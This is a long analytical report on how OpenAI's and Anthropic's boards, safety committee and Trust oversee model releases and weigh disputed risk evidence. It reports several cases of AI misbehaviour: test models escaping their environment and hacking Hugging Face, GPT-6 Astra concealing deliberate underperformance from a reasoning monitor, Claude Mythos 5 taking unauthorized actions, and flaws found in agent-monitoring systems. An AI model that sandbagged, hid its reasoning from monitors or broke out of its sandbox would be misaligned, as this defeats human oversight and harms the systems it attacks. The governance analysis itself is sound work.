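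If Altman released a model after the committee had ordered a halt, the Foundation could enforce its contract or replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him. But nearly everyone voting on those steps would also be a director of the company. California's attorney general could also sue in San Francisco for breach of the memorandum, though by then customers might already be using the model.

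OpenAI published a second document in May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it complies with California's SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain describes it as a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, partly because it omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches Critical. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. California can fine OpenAI for violating the newer document, but the committee may be the main body able to insist on promises that appear only in the older one.

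It is also disputed whether OpenAI still has its preparedness team, which handles testing. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

### How independent the committee is

In early September 2026, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Altman sat on both boards, so he helped govern the charity that oversaw him.

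Both attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to find another director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the total required as two, including the committee's chair. OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince in July 2026, but neither counted because they joined both boards. Each also runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. Paul Christiano's appointment that September met the requirement a few weeks before the deadline.

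Christiano joins Kolter as a committee member with no vote on the company's board. Any other members sit on both boards. If the committee had five members and decided by majority, Kolter and Christiano would need one more vote to halt a model. Boards can usually also change who sits on their committees. The California memorandum requires notice of changes to the committee's authority but does not mention changes to its membership.

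On paper, both boards have the same duty on safety, which makes their overlap less of a problem. The company's directors must also put the mission first when they decide a safety question. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties, taught by outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer. The training may remind them to put the mission first, but it doesn't show whether they do.

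A lack of staff may limit the committee more than its membership does. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for the Foundation on overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Yet the memorandum lets the Foundation's board settle disputes over resources in its own favor. If the committee lacks staff, the most likely reason is that the Foundation has not insisted on having them.

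### The release of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not one of those models, but within weeks OpenAI had reason to think it was even better at hacking than they were.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 21 | Disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, after which it paused some training for two weeks |
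| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and promised to revise the Preparedness Framework |
| August 28 | Restarted that training run |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

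Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported the news of August 7. A Critical rating means a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI chose the more cautious rating after tests gave mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how Astra broke into a test build of a widely used browser after 29 hours, then adapted the attack to the official release in another 12. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

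The system card also contains the clearest public account of who approved the release, in a sentence that names no individual. According to that sentence, an internal report on Astra's safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient.

In three announcements from those weeks, OpenAI presented the pauses and the release as the company's decisions and did not mention the committee (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026; *Path to Astra*, 2026; *Safety overview*, 2026). According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI did say that the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

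OpenAI attached conditions to Astra's release. Automated monitors check Astra's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and can stop a task that looks unauthorized. Accounts that seem risky get a version that refuses more requests. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with vetted defenders to follow.

The committee would have had evidence both for releasing Astra and for waiting. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, Sol targeted off-limits systems in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

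But Astra was also better at hiding its reasoning. When researchers told it to do badly on one test without getting caught, a monitor that read its reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute did not have time to finish testing how well people could monitor Astra on longer tasks. Sensible directors could have approved the release on this evidence or asked for a few more weeks.

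OpenAI may also have broken its own rules. Under the framework, it should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. It had planned to add those safeguards to the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework when Astra reached that level. Not For Private Gain objects that the company improvised. In OpenAI's defense, before it finalized Astra's rating, it had set stricter requirements in August and paused much of the work that didn't meet them. The committee could have held Astra back until the new framework was ready, but nothing public shows whether it considered doing so.

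### The committee's record

Kolter testified on May 12, 2026, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay." He said the committee had asked for more information on many other occasions, and some of those requests also delayed a model. He said nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee does something. He was under oath and in a position to know, though he had reason to make his committee look effective at a trial in which OpenAI was a defendant. According to the memorandum, the committee's authority comes from a board resolution of September 2024, so the two formal requests he described were made over about 20 months. He testified months before the Astra decision.

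The testimony leaves out how long the delays lasted and what they cost. Waiting a week for a missing test result would cost OpenAI far less than holding back a finished model that would earn billions. Without those details, the lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee's judgment or that the committee has never asked for anything they minded giving. The committee is not publicly known to have stopped a release altogether.

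Outsiders can learn little about OpenAI's safety committee from a year in which it doesn't publicly halt a release. A committee that executives take seriously would seldom need to halt one, because staff who expected a hard review would fix problems beforehand. OpenAI also has little reason to announce a delay to a model that customers have never heard of. A committee that approved everything would leave the same public record. Suppose, for illustration, that an active committee would publicly halt a release in one year out of ten and an idle one never would. Someone who began with even odds that the committee was active should still put the chance at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1), or about 47%, after a year with no public halt.

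OpenAI could settle much of this question by publishing when the committee voted, what it asked for and how long each delay lasted, leaving out technical details that might help attackers. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose when and how the committee used its powers.

### Compared with the board of 2023

Fried, who co-wrote the paper on Ben & Jerry's risk, told Gioino that OpenAI's directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". But Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business.

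Fried and Aprill are making different comparisons, and both are probably right. Fried is concerned that investors cannot restrain the Foundation's directors. If so, the committee's power to stop a model is real. Aprill compares the agreement with what OpenAI first wanted, and doubts the directors' motives more than their powers. Because so many of them also serve on the company's board, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

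The committee can delay a single model, which is a narrower measure than the directors' dismissal of Altman in 2023. Employees who threatened to leave over the dismissal might accept a month's delay, since it would not threaten their jobs or the company's survival. They would probably stop accepting it if it became long and expensive.

A long delay would cost the Foundation money too. If it lowered OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation's stake would lose about $10 billion, ten times the minimum the Foundation had planned in March to spend over the following year. The committee's members are not supposed to count stockholders' losses when deciding a safety question. But a director could reason that the Foundation's money serves the mission because it pays for charitable work. Outsiders would have no way of knowing whether a director had reasoned this way.

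OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Fried told Gioino that if the company's structure made this difficult, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. California and the Foundation would both have to consent to any change in California's memorandum, and most of the directors deciding for the Foundation also sit on the company's board.

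## What directors are told about risk

The members of OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but they work part-time and do not test models themselves. Like Anthropic's trustees and the directors of other AI companies, they hear about a danger after other people have measured, interpreted and summarized it. Any of those people can leave something out without meaning to mislead anyone.

### From a test result to a board paper

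Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model helps novices with the laboratory skills behind biological weapons. It gives 20 novices the model and another 20 only the internet, and sets both groups the same harmless task. Twelve people succeed with the model and six without it. The invented documents below show how this result might reach the board.

| Document | What it contains | What it leaves out |
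|---|---|---|
| Test result | 12 of 20 succeeded with the model, 6 of 20 without it | How a more skilled or patient user would do |
| Safety team's reading | The model raised the success rate by 30 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 1 to 59 | An argument within the team about whether the harmless task resembles the real one |
| Executive's summary | The model gives novices some help, but the evidence is uncertain and filters block most such requests | The size of the effect, and how often the filters fail |
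| Board paper | Biological risk: low | The uncertainty |

The safety team calculated its range with a standard formula for comparing two groups. The difference between the success rates, 60% and 30%, is 30 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 20) = 0.15, and 1.96 × 0.15 is about 0.29, or 29 points either way. The model may therefore have almost no effect, or it may raise novices' success rate by nearly 60 points. Every document in the table is defensible, but a director who reads only the last one will not learn that twice as many novices succeeded with the model. An alarmed team could mislead the board in the other direction by reporting that the model doubles success without saying how uncertain that is.

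In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Without them, a model can look less capable than it is. The company disclosed these omissions in an internal report and thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

Sometimes directors are not told about a problem because nobody at the company has noticed it. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests. Anthropic then revised one of its earlier ratings of chemical and biological risk upward, though to no higher than "low". During those months, even a director who asked the right question would have received a wrong answer, because the staff answering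 honestly did not know about the gap.

The public version of that report is 186 pages long. At two minutes a page, a director would need more than six hours to read it, so most directors probably rely on a summary, and whoever writes the summary chooses which doubts to include.

AI systems are also starting to take part in this process. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of one of the company's risk assessments. In its current safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic expects that AI systems might eventually do much of the analysis behind such assessments. The company recommends very high standards of proof because by then these systems might also be able to manipulate the evidence.

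### What reaches OpenAI's committee

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, sees the same safety papers as the company's board, so executives would find it hard to tell the board and the committee different things. His access does not help if executives tell both groups too little.

The committee could probably also obtain an outside review. The company must supply the resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the committee can halt a release until reviewers finish. Reviewers also need enough time, and the UK's AI Security Institute had too little to complete one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

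Outsiders can find faults that management has missed. In 2026 two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to July 21, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on the news site Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this. A board committee briefed only by OpenAI's staff would have had little reason to doubt the monitoring.

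### What reaches Anthropic's board and Trust

Anthropic's framework requires the company to produce regular risk reports, in which it explains how dangerous it judges its models to be and why. The August 2026 report covers February to July, so it came out after Anthropic had released some of the models it discusses. Directors who read a report like this can influence only later decisions. The report also covers a separate review that takes place before staff start using a new model internally.

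Directors sometimes have to approve a risk report before the company goes ahead. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's February 2026 version by the AI governance research center GovAI, the board and the Trust must approve the report if the decision to go ahead relies partly on "marginal risk". This is the danger a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Requiring approval in this case is sensible, because a company could justify almost any release by pointing to a less careful competitor.

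Since April 29, 2026, the Trust has also had the right to request an outside review of a risk report, approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, and receive regular briefings from the company. According to press reports, trustees also get notice of model launches and meet Anthropic's leaders as often as every other week. By comparison, Alphabet's full board met eight times in 2025.

Frequent meetings help trustees ask better questions, but the executives they are supposed to check still supply the answers. The right to request an outside review is more valuable because it gives trustees information that management did not write. A request may be weaker than an order, though executives would find it awkward to refuse people who elect a majority of the board. The Trust's power to approve reviewers lets it reject one who is too friendly to management, but it cannot choose a reviewer itself. The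 framework is voluntary, and Anthropic issued five versions of it between February and July 2026, so the company could take these rights away.

According to GovAI, outside review is compulsory when a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the public report "significantly redacted". In the July version of the framework, the first condition depends on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic reaches this threshold if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automated research could plausibly explain much of the increase.

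"Double the rate" here means that one year brings as much progress as two years used to. If effective computing power normally increases ninefold each year, double the rate would be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). A dispute over whether the rate is slightly below or slightly above double can therefore decide whether anyone outside the company has to check the report.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

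This dispute arose over the August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic also showed METR a less definite private version. The company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

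In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

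Anthropic's public wording was accurate by the company's central estimate, but it was misleading because nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Readers would have thought the threshold was some way off, while the company's staff thought they might have passed it.

METR published a second, larger study the same day. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

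Scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Simple summaries can omit most of this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by describing the company as developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". That is a fair summary, but it omits the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. A board paper could do the same. It could also confuse how much faster staff work with how much faster models improve. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but this does not mean that the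 company's models were improving 12 times faster.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check.

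Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. A director worried about safety would probably want to know that split.

METR's findings are about how a private report differed from a public one, so they are only indirect evidence of what directors saw. Anthropic's directors knew about the company's doubts if they read the private version, but not if they read only the public version or a summary like it. Anthropic's staff had put their doubts in writing, and the public version stated them more weakly. The written record is mildly reassuring, because directors can ask for internal documents and the company has no good reason to hide trade secrets from them. Trustees can also ask for these documents, with some exceptions.

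Full access might not have settled the matter either. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to read it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' study. It looked to Cotra as though Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, while METR's formal review had called this only plausible for the July models. The two statements are compatible because the models improved between July and October.

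METR had also reviewed Anthropic's reports earlier in the year. In March, METR (2026) found that a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of the February risk report. It then updated its review and expected Anthropic to change the public report to match.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers' conclusions did not change. But they worked only from the company's own internal report, which made it easier to find weak arguments than missing facts. METR has also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions, so even an independent evaluator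 has some reason to soften its criticism.

### Scores for written policies

Most AI companies have not opened their files to outsiders in this way, so researchers usually have to judge them by their published policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each score, they quoted the relevant text and explained their reasoning.

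The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. The governance group covers board oversight, decision-making, people who can challenge management, audits, company culture and openness to the public.

| What Stelling and colleagues scored | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole framework | Anthropic highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, median 18% |
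| Governance group | Median 20%; a company that copied the best practice on every point would get 75% |
| A dedicated executive in charge of risk | Anthropic 75%; G42, Cohere and Microsoft 25% each; median 0% |
| Internal audit | Seven of the twelve companies at 0% |

Companies could raise their governance scores a lot by copying one another, which suggests that technical difficulty is not the main obstacle. Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Such frameworks would do little to help a director work out when management must consult the board.

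The scores measure what companies promise in their policies, and Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may behave differently. A company whose board questions its safety team every week would get no credit for this if its policy did not mention it. A company could also score well for a committee that never meets. Companies get credit for making a commitment, regardless of its quality, and the scoring involves judgment. The criteria follow a method that Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, had helped develop, so outside experts might have weighted them differently. Anthropic has also rewritten its framework since the study.

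Anthropic's high score for having a risk executive shows another limit of this approach. McCandlish, who now holds that post, is a co-founder with a very large stake in the company. However well he does the job, he is part of management, so directors who want a second opinion on management's judgment need to ask someone else.

### Auditors who report to the board

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes an internal audit team that would check whether the company's risk management works. Its members would be company employees but would report to the board, usually through its audit committee, rather than to senior executives.

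The proposal follows the Three Lines Model, which most publicly traded companies have adopted. At an AI company, the first line would be the people who build and sell models and are responsible for the risks. The second would be specialists, such as a safety team, who support and challenge the first. The third would be internal auditors, who can check the other two because they have no part in the main business.

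In the biological example, an internal auditor could compare the board paper with the original test and tell directors that the paper had left out the range, without having to decide how dangerous the model was. An auditor who regularly checked that the safety filters were running might also have found Anthropic's classifier gap in less than eleven months.

Schuett acknowledges that internal auditors slow a company down, that senior managers can win them over, and that they are useful only if they can recognize bad practices. Recognizing bad practices is particularly hard in AI, because few people understand how to test the newest models and most of those who do already work on them. The article cites research linking internal audit to better internal controls and less fraud in ordinary companies. But an auditor checking for fraud can look for a false entry in the accounts, while experts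 still disagree about what a sound test for catastrophic risk would be.

Most developers do not appear to have set up an internal audit team that answers to the board by the end of 2025, when seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit. The other five earned at least some credit, but a policy can mention internal audits without creating such a team. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft probably already have internal auditors, since most listed companies do, and their boards could extend that work to dangerous models.

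### Staff who go to directors

Employees can also tell directors what a summary leaves out. OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since its new board reformed its policies after the events of 2023. Anthropic's policy for reporting violations of its safety framework forbids retaliation. In February 2026, the company added more ways to report a problem and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

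A channel for reporting violations works well for a skipped test or a missing safeguard, but less well when the risk itself is in dispute. If a researcher believes a model is dangerous even though it passed every test the framework requires, there is no violation to report. OpenAI's safety committee could still act on the researcher's warning, but someone would first have to bring it to the committee.

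Staff warnings can also reach directors too late. Under California's quarterly reporting rule, a concern raised at a random time would take about six weeks on average to reach them, but OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical. Urgent warnings therefore have to go straight to directors.

Schuett suggests internal auditors could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. The auditors would have the authority to look at records and question the people involved before directors acted on a complaint. In 2023 Sutskever sent OpenAI's directors accusations, most of which he had not checked, and the directors had no such auditors to ask.

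## How much evidence is enough to act

Even with full and honest reports, directors have to decide how strong the evidence must be before they restrict or delay a model. Waiting for proof may allow the release of a dangerous model, but if they act on every warning, they will hold back useful products needlessly, and staff may stop taking them seriously.

### Four standards of evidence

A board can wait for an accident or a near miss before it acts. Anthropic responded this way in the summer of 2026, when it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. This standard works when early accidents are small and resemble later ones, but it fails if the first accident is catastrophic.

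A company that uses a tested threshold decides in advance which test result would indicate danger and what it will do if a model reaches it, so it can act before anyone gets hurt. A more cautious board acts whenever the company cannot rule out the danger, even if no test has confirmed it. A board can act even earlier, on a forecast about a model that does not exist yet.

In the invented biology test described earlier, the model raised novices' success rate by 30 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 1 to 59. Suppose the company's previous model had produced a gain of 15 points, and the company had decided before the test that a gain of 40 would be dangerous.

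| When the board acts | Who has to prove what | Error it risks | Decision in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| After harm has occurred | Critics must show that the model has done damage | Harmful release | Release, since no one has come to harm |
| When a test result crosses the threshold | Testers must show a gain of 40 points | Harmful release if the test misses abilities; needless delay if it exaggerates them | Release, since 30 is below 40 |
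| When the company cannot rule out danger | The developer must show that the gain is below 40 points | Needless delay | Add safeguards or hold the model back, since the gain could be 59 |
| On a forecast | Forecasters must show that a later model will probably be dangerous | Needless delay if progress slows | Release this model, but strengthen safeguards before training the next, which could reach 45 or 60 |

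The choice of standard also affects whether a developer has a reason to pay for better evidence. With about 173 people in each group instead of 20, the range would narrow to 10 points either way, and a measured gain of 30 points would be just enough to rule out a true gain of 40. A developer would want that larger study if it had to rule out danger. If it only had to stay below the threshold, its existing result would already permit release, and a larger study could only put that permission at risk.

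### Informed directors can still be wrong

If stockholders sued over the release, a Delaware judge would focus on whether the directors had informed themselves rather than on the scientific question of whether the model really raises novices' success rate by 40 points.

Whether directors were informed is a legal question, separate from the scientific question of whether the model is dangerous. Directors who studied the full result and heard from both sides before approving the release were informed, even if a terrorist later uses the model. If they instead blocked the release after reading one alarming headline, they were uninformed, and a later study confirming the danger would not change that. A judge can settle the legal question from minutes and briefing papers, while the scientific question may stay open for years.

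A board can therefore satisfy the law without having any standard of evidence. After reading the same report, one board might demand proof of danger, while another, equally well informed, might demand proof of safety. A court would probably protect both. Good records make directors easier to defend but do not help them decide how much risk to accept.

### Five decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic has made several decisions based on disputed evidence since 2025. Under both the 2025 and 2026 versions of its safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework, make the final decision on a release.

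| | Claude Opus 4 safeguards, May 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview limits, April 2026 | Training pause, summer 2026 | Research threshold, November 10, 2026 | Training delay, November 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model might help novices make weapons of mass destruction | The model could help attackers break into software | Models might take unauthorized actions | AI is doubling the pace of AI progress | The next model needs better security and alignment |
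| Evidence | Indirect tests and outside testers' reports | Signs of a leap in hacking ability | Two incidents | Forecasts and the overall rate of progress | Management's judgment of its existing safeguards |
| Standard | Danger not ruled out | Ability shown, probably with no written threshold | Harm had occurred | Forecast | Forecast |
| Who decided | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the framework | Probably the same two executives | Not publicly known | "We", in a company filing | "We", in the chief executive's essay |
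| Board and Trust | Executives had to tell both before release; neither had to approve | Trustees reportedly advised limits; the board's role is not publicly known | Not publicly known | No known vote by either | No known vote by either |
| Cost | Moderate extra computing and some wrongly blocked requests | About two months without general sales of a model of this class | Several weeks of some training | No required pause; extra safety work | At least six weeks on one training run |

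None of the five is a clear case of a company acting because a test result crossed a written threshold, although such thresholds are central to most safety frameworks.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) applied when the company released Claude Opus 4. A model reached one of its thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic had to show that each major new model was far enough below this threshold. If it could not, it had to treat the model as though it had reached the threshold.

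Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections, but "could not rule out the need". Opus 4 had done clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some indirect tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. A related model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved less and did not come close to the threshold for stronger protections.

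Anthropic added filters that scan requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. The filters used a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked harmless requests. The company also added more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Under the framework, it expected this level of security to occupy roughly 5% to 10% of its employees.

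Someone who doubts that chatbots help terrorists could object that the decision made users put up with blocked requests because of an unproven danger. Someone more worried could ask why Anthropic released the model while still evaluating it. The filters initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Testers had also found a few potentially effective ways around the filters, though Anthropic said it had identified fixes for them.

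A company can reasonably take a precaution on weak evidence if the precaution imposes little burden and is reversible. This is the best argument for Anthropic's decision to launch Opus 4 with the protections. Anthropic had started preparing them after Sonnet 3.7, so it could have them in place at launch, and it reserved the right to remove them if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

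The same standard is harder to apply when the only adequate response is to stop. Developers may never be able to rule out danger from a very capable model, so a board that required them to do so might never approve a release. Staff who know that admitting doubt will halt the company also have a strong reason to convince themselves that their doubts are minor.

The two executives had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Trust "before moving forward". Directors and trustees should therefore have heard about the Opus 4 decision in advance, but the launch did not need their approval. Directors who objected would have had to overrule the executives on their own initiative. It is not publicly known whether any of them objected.

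### Claude Mythos Preview

Critics of the Mythos restriction questioned how large the leap in hacking ability was. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

The review supports the restriction more than its skeptical title suggests. Attackers have to exploit the flaws they find, while defenders mainly need to find and repair them, so a model that is much better at exploiting flaws may help attackers more than defenders. But the review also weakens the case for giving the model to selected organizations so they could find flaws in their own software. If rivals were following the trend, the restriction could have given defenders a head start of about seven months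 at most.

Epoch AI published its findings about two months after Anthropic had to decide, so Anthropic could not have used them. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The release could mean that the original restriction was too cautious, or that Anthropic had used the time to build adequate safeguards.

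Anthropic probably had no written threshold to apply. The 2025 framework listed cyber operations as a subject for "ongoing assessment" and mentioned tiered access or a gradual release as possible responses. The July 2026 version has no cyber threshold in its main table. The version in force that April came between the two. Management appears to have chosen one of the responses mentioned in 2025, without a rule for when to use it.

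Neither framework required directors or trustees to vote on a restriction of this kind. Trustees encouraged the restriction, according to press reports, which suggests that executives consulted them, but the Trust has had a formal right to regular briefings only since April 29. There is no known public record of a board vote.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic changed its account of AI-accelerated research twice in the weeks before its share offering. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of its prospectus. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it announced that it had met its threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on the performance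 of its current models. It also removed the statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

A day before that announcement, Anthropic had published its assessment that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two findings are compatible because the earlier one concerns only that model, while the later one also covers models that Anthropic has yet to build.

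The framework's wording allowed this, because the company can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting a doubled pace of progress. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must compare the current rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The acceleration must also look likely to continue increasing.

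Acting on a forecast makes sense here because faster progress appears in benchmark scores only after the research that produced it. By the time the trend is clear, the company may already have trained a much more capable model.

The forecast is also nearly impossible for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Anthropic's redactions kept forecasts for future models, among other material, out of METR's published study. Zinner also reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The November determination may reflect faster progress since then, a different reading of the evidence, or both.

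Anthropic also had reasons to announce the result early. A company selling shares can reduce its legal risk by warning investors about a danger, and some investors may find rapidly accelerating research attractive. The forecast may still be right, but these incentives are a reason to want the evidence behind it.

The framework did not require Anthropic to stop anything once the company had met the threshold. Anthropic planned to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats from employees or AI systems. It also planned ambitious security projects and closer study of its models' behavior. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

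The filing does not identify who made the determination, and the framework does not require a vote by directors or trustees. US securities law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign its registration statement, so Anthropic's directors had some formal responsibility for the document. But directors often authorize someone else to sign amendments for them, and signing does not show that they debated the forecast. Nothing public shows whether the Trust was consulted or just informed.

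### The training delay

Anthropic announced its training delay 20 days later. The decision must have rested partly on a forecast, since the model did not exist yet and could not be tested. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He added that no incident had prompted the delay, which would move the start of training from November to January.

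*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay the chief executive published that September, argued that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up.

The main dispute is over how much the delay achieves. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that dangerous abilities would arrive only two to three days later, about 5% to 7% of that time, because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says its model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

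The group expects more from a less noticed part of the announcement, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. If the company kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

Amodei and the forecasters are measuring different things. Six weeks may be a large share of a company's lead over its rivals but have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Neither figure measures how much Anthropic can improve its security and alignment in that time, which was the stated purpose. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

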